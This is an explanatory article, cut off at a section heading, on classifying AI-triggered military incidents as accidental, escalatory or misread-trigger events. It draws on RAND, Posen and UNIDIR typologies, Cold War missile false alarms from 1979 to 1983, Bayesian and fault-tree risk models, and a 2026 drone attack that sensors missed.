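# Classifying AI-triggered military incidents and false alarms by cause

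## What counts as an AI-triggered incident, and the labels in use

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, sensors and the software that helps officers pick targets and courses of action. An AI-triggered incident is a military event in which the output or action of such a system was a necessary early step. Examples include a drone firing on the wrong vessel and a warning system reporting missiles that nobody has launched. The same event may be recorded as an accident, an escalation or a misread signal, and the label affects whom people blame, what they repair and how a rival government responds. Two events of 2026, the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, have made the choice of label a practical matter.

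"Necessary" means that without the system's output the event would not have happened, or not in that form. If a targeting tool proposed a building that was already on a paper list, and the staff would have struck it that week anyway, the tool did not trigger the strike. Investigators cannot rerun the week to check, so they have to rely on logs, timings and testimony, and they will often be able to conclude only that the output was probably necessary. The definition does not require a malfunction, so a system that works exactly as its designers intended can still trigger an incident.

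"AI" also needs a definition. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) borrows one from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who defines AI as an engineered system that produces outputs for objectives people have set, learns from data and can improve its own behaviour. Much military software does not meet this definition. Decision-support programs date from the 1970s, for example, and the early ones used handwritten decision trees, so they were automated but not AI. Many well-documented military errors involve these older automated systems, or no computer at all, and so are not AI-triggered incidents. They are still good evidence of how crews treat a display that presents its output as certain, how long commanders wait before acting and whether the other government believes an explanation, but they can't show how often a trained model errs.

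The label given to an incident affects how a government should respond. In an invented case, a navy's patrol drone in a disputed strait classifies a fishing boat as an attacking speedboat and opens fire. Four fishermen die, and two days later their government shells the drone's base. If the software was at fault, engineers have to retrain or withdraw it, and every other drone that uses it is suspect. If the officer on watch ignored a plain warning, the navy has a disciplinary case and may be able to keep the software. If the drone followed its rules, but the rules were too loose for a strait full of fishermen, the urgent job is to send the other government a diplomatic message before it concludes that the shooting was policy.

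### Weapons, sensors and decision aids

Wood and colleagues object to arguing about "military AI" as if it were one thing, because a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. Their survey covers uses from autonomous weapons to logistics and office work. To classify incidents, it is enough to distinguish weapons, sensors and decision aids.

An AI-enabled weapon acts on the world directly. Some weapons hand control to software only for the last stretch of an attack, for instance when the radio link to the operator drops. Others run a whole engagement without a person, and some fly or sail in swarms. Classification depends on the last moment at which a person could have prevented the attack. A person has normally chosen the target before last-stretch guidance takes over, but the last human choice for a fully autonomous weapon may be the order to deploy it, hours earlier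 and many miles away.

A sensor only reports, so its errors are either false alarms (warnings of threats that do not exist) or missed detections (real threats it fails to report). Engineers can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. If they lower the amount of evidence needed to trigger a warning, the system will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. A navy that pushes for fewer false alarms after one incident may therefore increase the risk of missing a real attack later.

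A decision aid is software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or recommends actions while a person formally decides. The line between decision aids and sensors is blurry. MetaConstellation, from the American software company Palantir, does the work of both. It combines satellite, radar, acoustic and ship-tracking data with social media posts, and picks out vehicles and structures in the images. According to the company, it also alerts users when conditions they have set are met and answers questions in plain English. The distinction still matters because the errors differ. A sensor can only be wrong about the facts, whereas a decision aid can have the facts right and still give dangerous advice. Large language models, the type of software behind ChatGPT, can fail in both ways. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) lists false information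 and omissions among their faults, and also reviews studies in which models recommended escalation without any malfunction.

It is uncertain how much such advice influences decisions to go to war. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, write that to their knowledge no government yet uses an AI-enabled aid in deciding whether to resort to force, except indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. That exception is large, because a leader who has never used the software may still read a summary that depends on it, and that influence is hard to trace afterwards.

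### Where an error can enter

An error can enter at five points before a shot is fired: the data, the model, the interface, the operator and the commander. The invented drone can illustrate all five. Its builders may have trained it on many warships and speedboats but very few wooden boats with outboard motors. The data may have been fine but the model brittle, meaning that it does well on familiar inputs and badly on slightly strange ones, such as the same boat at dusk in a swell. The model may have put the chance of an attack at 60 per cent, which the interface showed as a red symbol with no number. The nets may have been plainly visible on the camera feed, but the officer on watch trusted the red symbol anyway. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Or a commander may have sent the drone into crowded waters with rules that suited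 the open sea.

Assaad and Williams treat the software and its makers as one system because people make choices at each of these points. The choices they list range from selecting training data to deciding how a model's output reaches the user. Their example of data from the wrong setting is Lavender, a tool that the Israeli military has used since 2023 to identify targets in Gaza. It drew on a database of public data that people had annotated in civilian contexts.

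An error can also spread from one part of a system to another. Assaad and Williams imagine a system for advising a government on the use of force. One set of models watches sensor feeds for departures from peacetime patterns, and another searches reports, transcripts and news for anything unusual. Both feed a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to a further set of models that propose strategies to the same leader. A single bad sensor reading would then reach the leader twice, once as a threat and once as a plan for meeting it, and the plan would look like confirmation. Looking for a single point of entry may be a mistake in such a case, because the bad reading came from the sensor but the false corroboration came from how the parts were connected.

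In *AI and International Security* (2023), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Ioana Puscas separates safety failures, which nobody intends, from cybersecurity failures, in which an attacker corrupts how a system learns or acts. The two might look identical on a drone operator's screen. She also counts both too much and too little reliance on a system as risks, so overriding a correct warning and obeying a false one are related errors.

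Outsiders will often be unable to find the point of entry. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that military secrecy forced them to make educated guesses about some systems, even though they were describing systems in general and there was no accident for anyone to hide. After an incident, the system's owner holds the logs and has reasons to release them selectively.

### Typologies that sort by intention

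The older vocabulary for such events comes from the study of escalation. In 2004 a war game for the US Air Force escalated out of control, surprising both the players and the people running it. After several such episodes, the Air Force commissioned a study from RAND, an American research organisation. Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and their colleagues published it in 2008 as *Dangerous Thresholds*, which defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Under this definition, thresholds depend on the participants' perceptions, so more violence is not always escalation, and a step that one side regards as routine may seem grave to the other.

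Late in NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners assigned Tomahawk cruise missiles to an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. These were the first cruise missiles of the campaign, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders took their use for a major escalation. No equipment had failed, and the planners had done their work competently.

RAND divides escalation by mechanism. In deliberate escalation, a combatant intentionally raises the level of the conflict to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. In inadvertent escalation, a combatant acts intentionally but does not consider the act escalatory, while the enemy does. The Tomahawks are an example. Accidental escalation begins with a mistake, as when a crew bombs the wrong target or strays across a border, or when leaders fail to maintain discipline or set proper rules of engagement (the orders that set out when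 a unit may use force). RAND recommends deterrence against deliberate escalation. For inadvertent escalation, it recommends working out the enemy's thresholds and stating one's own, and for accidental escalation, better rules, training and command. Misclassifying an incident can lead to the wrong remedy, since threatening punishment will not make a drone better at identifying targets.

According to RAND, it is almost axiomatic that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons", but autonomous weapons make that harder to maintain. A more workable rule is that people intend a use of force if they pick the target themselves or if it belongs to a class they told the system to attack. The admiral meant the drone to sink attackers, so the shot at a fishing boat was an accident, because the boat was outside that class and nobody picked it out. If approving the drone's rules were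 enough to make the fatal shot intentional, no misfire would ever be an accident, since somebody has always approved something. If only the final pull of the trigger counted, every shot by an autonomous weapon would be an accident, including the ones its owner wanted.

The rule separates two kinds of error that RAND's "wrong targets" combines. In the first, a bomb drifts onto the building next to its target. In the second, a pilot deliberately bombs a hospital, mistaking it for a barracks. Both are unintended engagements, meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, but only the first is an accident in the strict sense, because nobody chose the building that was hit. Most errors by decision aids will resemble the second case, because a person approves the target.

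Barry Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, uses "inadvertent" more narrowly, to mean escalation from conventional to nuclear war that naturally accompanies ordinary fighting on land, at sea or in the air. He excludes both a preference for going nuclear and what the summary of his book calls "mindless accident". Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, had already warned of pressures that drive leaders toward decisions they "neither intend nor wish to make".

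A 2021 issue brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes two ways that dual-capable systems, which can serve nuclear or conventional missions, could lead to inadvertent nuclear escalation. In the first, a state hits such a system with conventional weapons, and the enemy fears that a disarming nuclear attack will follow. In the second, a state uses a dual-capable aircraft or missile for a conventional mission, and the enemy cannot be sure that it carries no nuclear warhead. The likelihood of either is disputed. In its recommendations, the Atlantic Council says that the United States can plan to strike such targets "without undue fear of inadvertent nuclear escalation", and that leaders may even avoid attacking them because the risk is so obvious.

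The misclassified fishing boat falls outside Posen's category because it was a mindless accident. The category would cover a case in which a targeting aid correctly identifies an enemy radar and recommends it as a target for sound military reasons, an officer approves, and the radar turns out to serve the enemy's nuclear warning network as well. An inquiry that looked only for malfunctions would find none, because the data and the model had no faults and the officer read the screen correctly.

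UNIDIR's typology concerns nuclear weapons alone. Wilfred Wan, in *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2019), distinguishes four paths to their use and attaches remedies to each.

| Path to nuclear use | Definition | Examples | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal | Use in line with declared policy, including its ambiguities | Reply to a nuclear attack; response to a threat to the state's existence | Stigmatise use; narrow and clarify the conditions for it |
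| Escalatory | Use that grows out of a conflict or crisis already under way | Pre-emptive strike; battlefield use | More predictability; nuclear restraint; crisis prevention |
| Unauthorised | Use without the state's sanction, or by non-state actors | Rogue officials; nuclear terrorism | Stronger safeguards; better risk assessment |
| Accidental | Use linked to error | Technical malfunction; use after a false alarm | Safety features; operator control; limits on the consequences of error |

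Wan arrived at four paths because one case did not fit the usual division into intentional and inadvertent use. A leader who orders a launch after a false alarm acts deliberately but in error, which Wan says "blurs lines of intentionality". He classes this as accidental use. A Dutch policy brief of 2018, which he also discusses, gave it a separate category, intended use based on incorrect assumptions. Wan fairly objects that the Dutch scheme left no room for use that is simply deliberate, but its separate category for mistaken launches seems the better choice. A leader who launches in good faith on bad information has little in common with a warhead that explodes in a fire, and the two problems need different fixes.

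Wan says that the boundaries between his categories are not strict, and that accidental use could count as "inherently unauthorized". One incident he describes, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, is hard to classify. The US Navy dropped depth charges and hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface. The crews did not understand the signal well and sometimes took it for an attack, and one captain ordered an officer to prepare a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know was on board. By some accounts, he held back only after consulting his fellow officers. Wan treats this as near-escalatory use. But there is some dispute over whether the captain needed an order from Moscow. If he did, a launch would have been unauthorised, so the label depends on Soviet launch procedure.

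Peczeli (2023) adopts the four paths and finds that routes to nuclear use still fall into largely the same categories as four decades ago, and that the main change is in which ones matter most. UNIDIR's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) sorts proposed measures into eight groups, including arms control, crisis management and operational measures. Because it classifies remedies, it helps diplomats who have already identified the problem.

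The three typologies all classify incidents by what people intended or authorized. RAND uses what a combatant meant to do and how he expected the enemy to interpret it. Posen uses whether leaders wanted the outcome they were being pushed toward. Wan uses what a state's policy or chain of command had sanctioned, with error as the remaining category. None of them distinguishes a gap in the training data from a badly designed screen or a tired officer. All three faults would be classed as "accidental", if anywhere, and that label doesn't help whoever has to repair the system.

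Puscas's taxonomy starts instead with faults in the technology and in the way people work with it, then lists three risks to global security: miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. She describes how the faults lead to these risks. For example, a system that is not robust malfunctions, and the malfunction can lead to miscalculation between states. This is much closer to what an engineer needs. But her scheme classifies risks in advance, and a single past event would fall into several of its categories, as a safety failure, a case of automation bias and an escalation.

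### Accidental, escalatory and misread-trigger events

Three labels are enough to describe most incidents, provided that more than one can apply to the same incident. An accidental event is a use of force or a movement of a weapon that no responsible person intended. An escalatory event is an action or recommendation that raises the level of a conflict, even if the system worked as designed. A misread-trigger event is one in which a person or system mistakes a harmless or different event for a hostile act, and this starts a response.

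"Accidental" describes intention, "escalatory" describes effect, and "misread-trigger" describes perception. An event can fit one label without the others. A missile that leaves its launcher during maintenance and falls unseen into the sea is only accidental. A government's bombing of a capital city after a week of debate is only escalatory. If fighters take off because a radar crew mistook a flock of geese for bombers, the event is a misread trigger. It is also a close call if someone spots the geese before a shot is fired, since a close call is an error that sets a military response in motion but that people catch before force is used. All three labels can also apply to one event, in which case a database or newspaper that records only one omits the other two.

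A false alarm is only the warning, while a misread-trigger event also requires that a response began. If the crew dismisses the warning and calls for a repair, there has been a false alarm but no misread-trigger event. Recording the two separately distinguishes the reliability of the machine from the judgement of the people around it.

The label "escalatory" is partly subjective. If RAND is right that escalation thresholds exist in the participants' minds, the effect of an act depends on who is on the receiving end, and one side may sincerely deny an escalation that the other has experienced.

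### The fishing boat from three positions

The hypothetical drone's rules allow it to fire on attackers without human approval. A lieutenant on shore watches the feed and has eight seconds to abort. The screen shows a red symbol for a fast attack craft, and she believes it and lets the drone fire.

From the lieutenant's position, this is a misread-trigger event. First the software and then the lieutenant mistook a harmless boat for a hostile one, and a response followed. It is less clear whether she would also call it an accident. She did not choose to fire, but she had a chance to stop the shot and saw no reason to. Designers create this ambiguity whenever they give an operator a veto and very little time to use it, and an inquiry can blame either her or the machine almost as it chooses.

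The navy that owns the drone will call this an accident, and the facts support that label. No one picked out the boat, and fishing boats were not in the class of targets the drone was set to attack. The label also suits the navy because it moves attention toward the manufacturer or the lieutenant and away from the commander who sent a weapon with those rules into those waters. But RAND would classify the commander's lapse as accidental escalation too, so the label also covers the conduct the navy would prefer to leave out.

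The rival government has a wreck, four bodies and a drone that belongs to a navy it has a quarrel with, but it cannot inspect the classification log. It sees the shot as an escalatory event, very likely a deliberate one, and the shelling of the base as a measured reply. The drone's owner, who knows about the misclassification, describes the shelling as an escalation in response to a trigger that the rival misread, mistaking an accident for an attack. This second misreading, which involved no software, turned a fatal blunder into an exchange of fire between two states.

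In RAND's terms, the shot was accidental escalation and the shelling was deliberate, whatever mistake led to it. Someone decided to respond to the shot by shelling, and the historical record suggests that escalation nearly always involves such a decision. According to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents*, provocative incidents can escalate a crisis, but "truly inadvertent wars are rare", and few conflicts have broken out without authorisation from policymakers. If so, the label that matters most for peace is the one the rival applies in the first days, when it has less information than anyone else. That label also makes the event a crisis trigger, which is an act, event or change that leads a government to believe it faces a crisis. Crisis datasets record events from the perspective of that government, while AI incident databases tend to start with the system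 and the harm.

Small changes to the invented facts would change the labels, even though the boat would still be wrecked. If the lieutenant had pressed the button herself because of the same red symbol, the shot would no longer be accidental in the strict sense, because a responsible person chose that boat. It would still be a misread-trigger event and an unintended engagement. If the drone had recognised a fishing boat and fired because it had entered a zone that the drone's owner had closed to all traffic, the machine would not have misread anything, and the owner would have intended shots of that kind. The escalation would be inadvertent if the owner had not understood how the neighbours would react. If a third state had fed the drone false sensor data, hoping to start a fight, the fishermen's government would have shelled the wrong country, and the shot would be accidental for the drone's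 owner but deliberate for the third state.

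## False missile warnings, 1979 to 1983

Cold War missile-warning systems left detailed records of computers falsely reporting attacks. In November 1979, test data appeared on live American screens as a Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty chip made American screens show missiles that did not exist, and in September 1983, sunlight apparently set off a Soviet satellite's alarm. The computers in these cases were automated systems but not AI in today's sense, and nothing in the record suggests that any of them learned from data.

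### How American officers graded an alarm

American satellites detected the heat of rocket engines, and radars then tracked the missiles. The two sensors respond to different physical effects, so something that causes a false reading in one will not usually cause one in the other. Most of the data went to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. NORAD analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and that centre's alternate in Maryland. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to all four posts. A SAC officer therefore had two displays of any attack from submarines, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD.

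When a possible threat or ambiguous data appeared, officers at the four posts opened a conference call. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes three grades of conference call and gives the number held at each grade.

| Conference | Who takes part | 1979 | 1980, to 30 June |
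|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people as well, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 | 0 |

There were 3,850 missile display conferences in 547 days, or about seven a day. Officers evaluated a possible threat to North America in 147 of them (3.8 per cent), or one every 3.7 days. If all four threat assessment conferences followed from those 147, about one possible threat in 37 moved up to the next level of conference. No alarm had ever reached the highest level.

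The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. On 3 October 1979 a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and registered it as a missile launched from a submarine. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) says that William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning and found it "chilling". On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces fired four missiles in training, and Odom told his superior in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the possible track of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two alarms, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, began inside the warning system.

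*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. This seems to be a mistake, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), ranks the event below a threat assessment conference.

The table also has a gap in its coverage of false data from NORAD's own computers and communications equipment, the kind of failure that caused the two worst American alarms. According to Hart and Goldwater, all 3,703 routine conferences followed either a real physical signal or a change to the sensors. NORAD kept no records of these equipment failures before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only estimate that they happened two or three times a year.

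### November 1979: test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing software on the same computers that it used for live warning when a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on the regular displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls that story a distortion. How the test data reached the displays remains unexplained, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated".

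Displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon simultaneously showed a mass raid. Their agreement did not confirm an attack, because they all drew on the same false data. Ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada, and missile bases went on a low-level alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, which draws on New York Times reporting. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

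Officers then reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar sites, and neither showed an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. After about six minutes they decided that there was no threat. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that there was some scepticism from the start because tension between the two governments was low. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the outset, which would mean that the fighters took off on a warning that headquarters already doubted.

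The alarm was more frightening according to the memoirs of Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A third call cancelled the alarm a minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, which fits Gates's statement that exercise tapes were to blame. But Gates had heard the story second-hand, and the hour and the numbers fit June 1980 at least as well.

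On 14 November, three days after the press first reported the false alert, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially troubled by reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", although the two governments had agreed in 1971 on measures to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war.

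NORAD had requested a separate computer for testing before the alarm but did not receive the funding. After the alarm, it got a $16 million test facility away from the live system.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early summer of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

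Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described the events to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while the alternate Pentagon post showed 9,000. Nobody alerted any forces, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

The serious alarm came on 3 June, at about 2.26 a.m. in Washington:

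- SAC's screen showed 2 missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, where staff had no sign of any launch.
- Within two minutes of the first display, SAC sent its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft with orders to start the engines. The screen then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board.
- Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
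- After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles from submarines. The duty officer there called a missile display conference. His screen then showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had already landed.
- The duty officer moved up to a threat assessment conference, which ended 32 minutes after the first display. SAC ended its alert a minute later.

Officers at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater report three reasons: the displays fed directly by the sensors were empty, the missile counts followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different numbers. The chip was on NORAD's outgoing line, so NORAD's own screens never showed the false data. NORAD could therefore say with confidence that nothing was coming, but it could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

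According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon duty officer called the higher-level threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference set off preparations of its own, and the Pacific Command's flying command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours.

Three days later NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault came back. A program installed after 3 June to catch the error failed to do so. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles and the Pentagon's showed 6. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, although everyone now knew that the system was producing false warnings. NORAD promptly said that it had no confidence in the displays, but SAC still took 17 minutes to end its alert.

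The official explanation does not account for every false figure, since neither 9,000 nor 6 contains a 2. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests. The contractor still concluded that the chip was at fault, and the repairs dealt with the design as well as the part. NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled a warning, and installed a display of its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feed before sending crews to their aircraft. GAO attributed the failures of 1979 and 1980 to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages.

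Soviet officials asked about these alerts too, and the Secretary of State, Edmund Muskie, replied that human judgement was a safeguard against a false signal starting a war. Reporters asked whether Soviet duty officers could detect the American alert and respond with one of their own. An unnamed American official would not rule this out and said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Brown had advised Carter to make the repairs with "a minimum of publicity".

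### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

The evidence for the Soviet case is weaker. The fullest technical account, *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), is by outside analysts who worked from the satellite's orbit and the duty officer's later recollections.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow that checked satellite warnings before they went to the main early-warning centre. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm indicated a missile launch from the United States. Further warnings brought the count to five. The satellite, Cosmos 1382, viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Forden and colleagues calculated that the sun, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the satellite were then in line. Their best guess is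 that high clouds over Malmstrom reflected sunlight towards the satellite, with too little air above them to dim it.

Petrov judged the alarm false. He understood that the United States would start a war with a massive strike, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, which had entered service that year, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today notes. Radar was a weaker check than it had been in Colorado, though, because these radars could detect missiles only after the missiles rose above the horizon. They would also have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack.

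No one knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, though popular accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch anything, and several levels of command stood between him and a decision. Soviet planning at the time seems to have relied on absorbing a first strike and then retaliating. Petrov judged the alarm correctly under pressure from superiors who were telephoning for information. He believed that investigators afterwards tried to make him the scapegoat for a system that had gone into service too soon. The next year the Soviet Union apparently stationed another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle.

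The error was in the data in November 1979, in the link between the analysis and the screen in June 1980, and in the rules for interpreting a real sensor signal in 1983. The two American alarms were misread-trigger events and close calls, because aircraft took off or crews started engines. On present evidence, the Soviet one was only a false alarm, because there is no record that any forces moved.

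### Why most warnings of a rare attack are false

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it reports an attack, simply because attacks are so rare. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

P(attack | warning) = P(warning | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(warning)

The left-hand side is the probability that an attack is under way, given that the system has reported one. To take invented numbers, suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that the system reports 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. Over ten million days, the system would report 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms on the other 9,999,900 days. Of some 10,099 warnings, 99 would be real, which is just under 1 per cent.

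If a second sensor of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, also reports an attack, the probability of a real one rises to about 91 per cent. If it reports nothing, the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000. The American duty officers were in the second position, since the screens showed missiles and the sensors did not. Because the calculation requires independent sources, the three screens showing the same test program in November 1979 counted as one piece of evidence.

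The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose that in a grave crisis the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100. If the original system then gave a single warning, with no second sensor, the probability of a real attack would be about 91 per cent. Leaders should therefore believe a warning in a crisis that they should ignore in a quiet week, even though the system's error rate is the same. Leaders who overestimate the danger beforehand will also overestimate the chance that the alarm is real.

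### From false alarms to a rate of mistaken war

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a mathematical model of how such an alarm could end in a launch by the United States or Russia. They used fault trees, which are diagrams that work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could produce it. They treated alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that alarms arrive at random, independently of one another, at some average rate. In simplified form, the model comes down to one multiplication:

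rate of mistaken war = rate of false alarms × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability that an alarm that has passed the earlier checks also passes the next one. The last p is the probability that a leader told of an attack orders a launch.

The Senate figures give rates for the first steps from false alarm to mistaken war. If all 147 possible threats are treated as false alarms, there were 98 a year, and the 4 that went on to a threat assessment conference amount to about 2.7 a year. The rates for the remaining steps can only be guessed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 100 of those conferences would lead to a missile attack conference, and that a president would then launch in 1 case in 50. The rate of mistaken war would be 2.7 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.0005 a year, which is one in roughly 1,900 years and a 2 per cent chance over four decades. If a crisis made each of the two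 invented chances ten times larger, the rate would rise a hundredfold, and one month of crisis would carry as much risk as eight years of calm.

This is why Barrett and colleagues include the probability of a crisis in the model, along with the rate of false alarms. Public data for the model are scarce, as they acknowledge in the supplement, so the results are better for comparing policies than for predicting when a mistaken war would occur. They tested keeping each country's missile submarines further from the other's coast, which would give the other side more time to check an alarm, and having both countries lower their alert level part of the time. Each policy reduced the risk of mistaken war in the model. Their own institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, cautions that someone should first work out the effect on other risks, including deliberate war. A later RAND paper found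 that the United States did not appear to consistently use any method to assess the risk of mistaken war.

### Normal accidents, and the case that the checks worked

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with little slack for catching mistakes. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this argument to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

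The June 1980 false alarm fits the theory well. Messages meant to test the communication lines produced the false attack warning, and the conference meant to end the incident led to a command aircraft taking off. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan also held that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape because that was easier than admitting the organisation was badly designed. He thought commanders might have launched the bombers or done worse if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a period of serious tension.

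Hart and Goldwater, by contrast, denied that the United States had been in any way close to nuclear war. They judged that the system as a whole had worked, because people recognised that the electronics had produced false information and prevented any irrevocable step. They thought SAC was right to start the bombers' engines, because the bombers had only minutes to escape a real attack and still needed further orders from senior leaders before they could attack anyone. A commentator at Warrior Maven relies on their report to argue that talk of a near miss is greatly exaggerated, and points out that no missile attack conference has ever taken place. GAO officials, however, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that false events had continued after the repairs.

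The two sides of this dispute are largely making different claims. Perrow and Sagan are right that failures recur, and Brown himself told Carter to expect another. The senators are right that officers caught these ones early, but it is less clear how reassuring that is. The first check has a long record, since duty officers stopped about 143 of 147 possible threats without escalating them. The later checks have almost no record, and even if none of four threat assessment conferences goes further, the true chance of one doing so could still be as high as 53 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The checks are also not fully independent, because a crisis would make the duty officer, the general and the president all more likely to believe the same alarm.

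The American officers were also lucky that neither fault affected the sensors, so they could check the warnings against the sensor data. If officers saw only a single assessment that software had produced from all the sensor data, they would have nothing to compare it with when the software was at fault.

### Missed detections

In June 1980, Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of stray data. They also called the balance between catching every launch and flooding the system with irrelevant signals "a continuing problem". The invented numbers from the Bayes example illustrate this trade-off. If engineers cut false alarms to one peaceful day in 10,000, but the system then catches only 90 per cent of attacks, a warning becomes about eight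 times as likely to be real, but the system misses one attack in ten instead of one in a hundred.

When sensors miss an attack, there is no alarm for anyone to question. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, a jet-powered Iranian Shahed drone hit an American logistics headquarters at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait in a vertical dive, killing six soldiers and wounding more than 30. In early December the Washington Post reported the findings of an unpublished Army investigation. Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the findings: "None of the sensors picked it up." A US official separately confirmed to the Associated Press that the drone had evaded the defences. According to Fakti's *US Air Defenses Failed to Detect Iranian Drone*, the technical reasons are in a separate classified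 report. None of these accounts mentions AI.

Survivors blame commanders as well as sensors, saying that commanders ignored intelligence warnings and refused requests for more defences. The investigators concluded that the site had several layers of protection against drones and recommended no disciplinary action. Both accounts could be true, and recording the cause only as "sensor failure" would omit the survivors' claims about command decisions.

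An earlier attack shows how easily the first explanation can be wrong. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, and officials at first suggested that the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone returning at about the same time. Within a week the military's initial assessment was that nobody had detected it, probably because it flew too low, according to The Washington Post's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*. If the first explanation was right, the base needed a better way to tell its own drones from the enemy's, but that would have made no difference if the drone was never detected.

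## Air defences that shot down the wrong aircraft, 1988 to 2026

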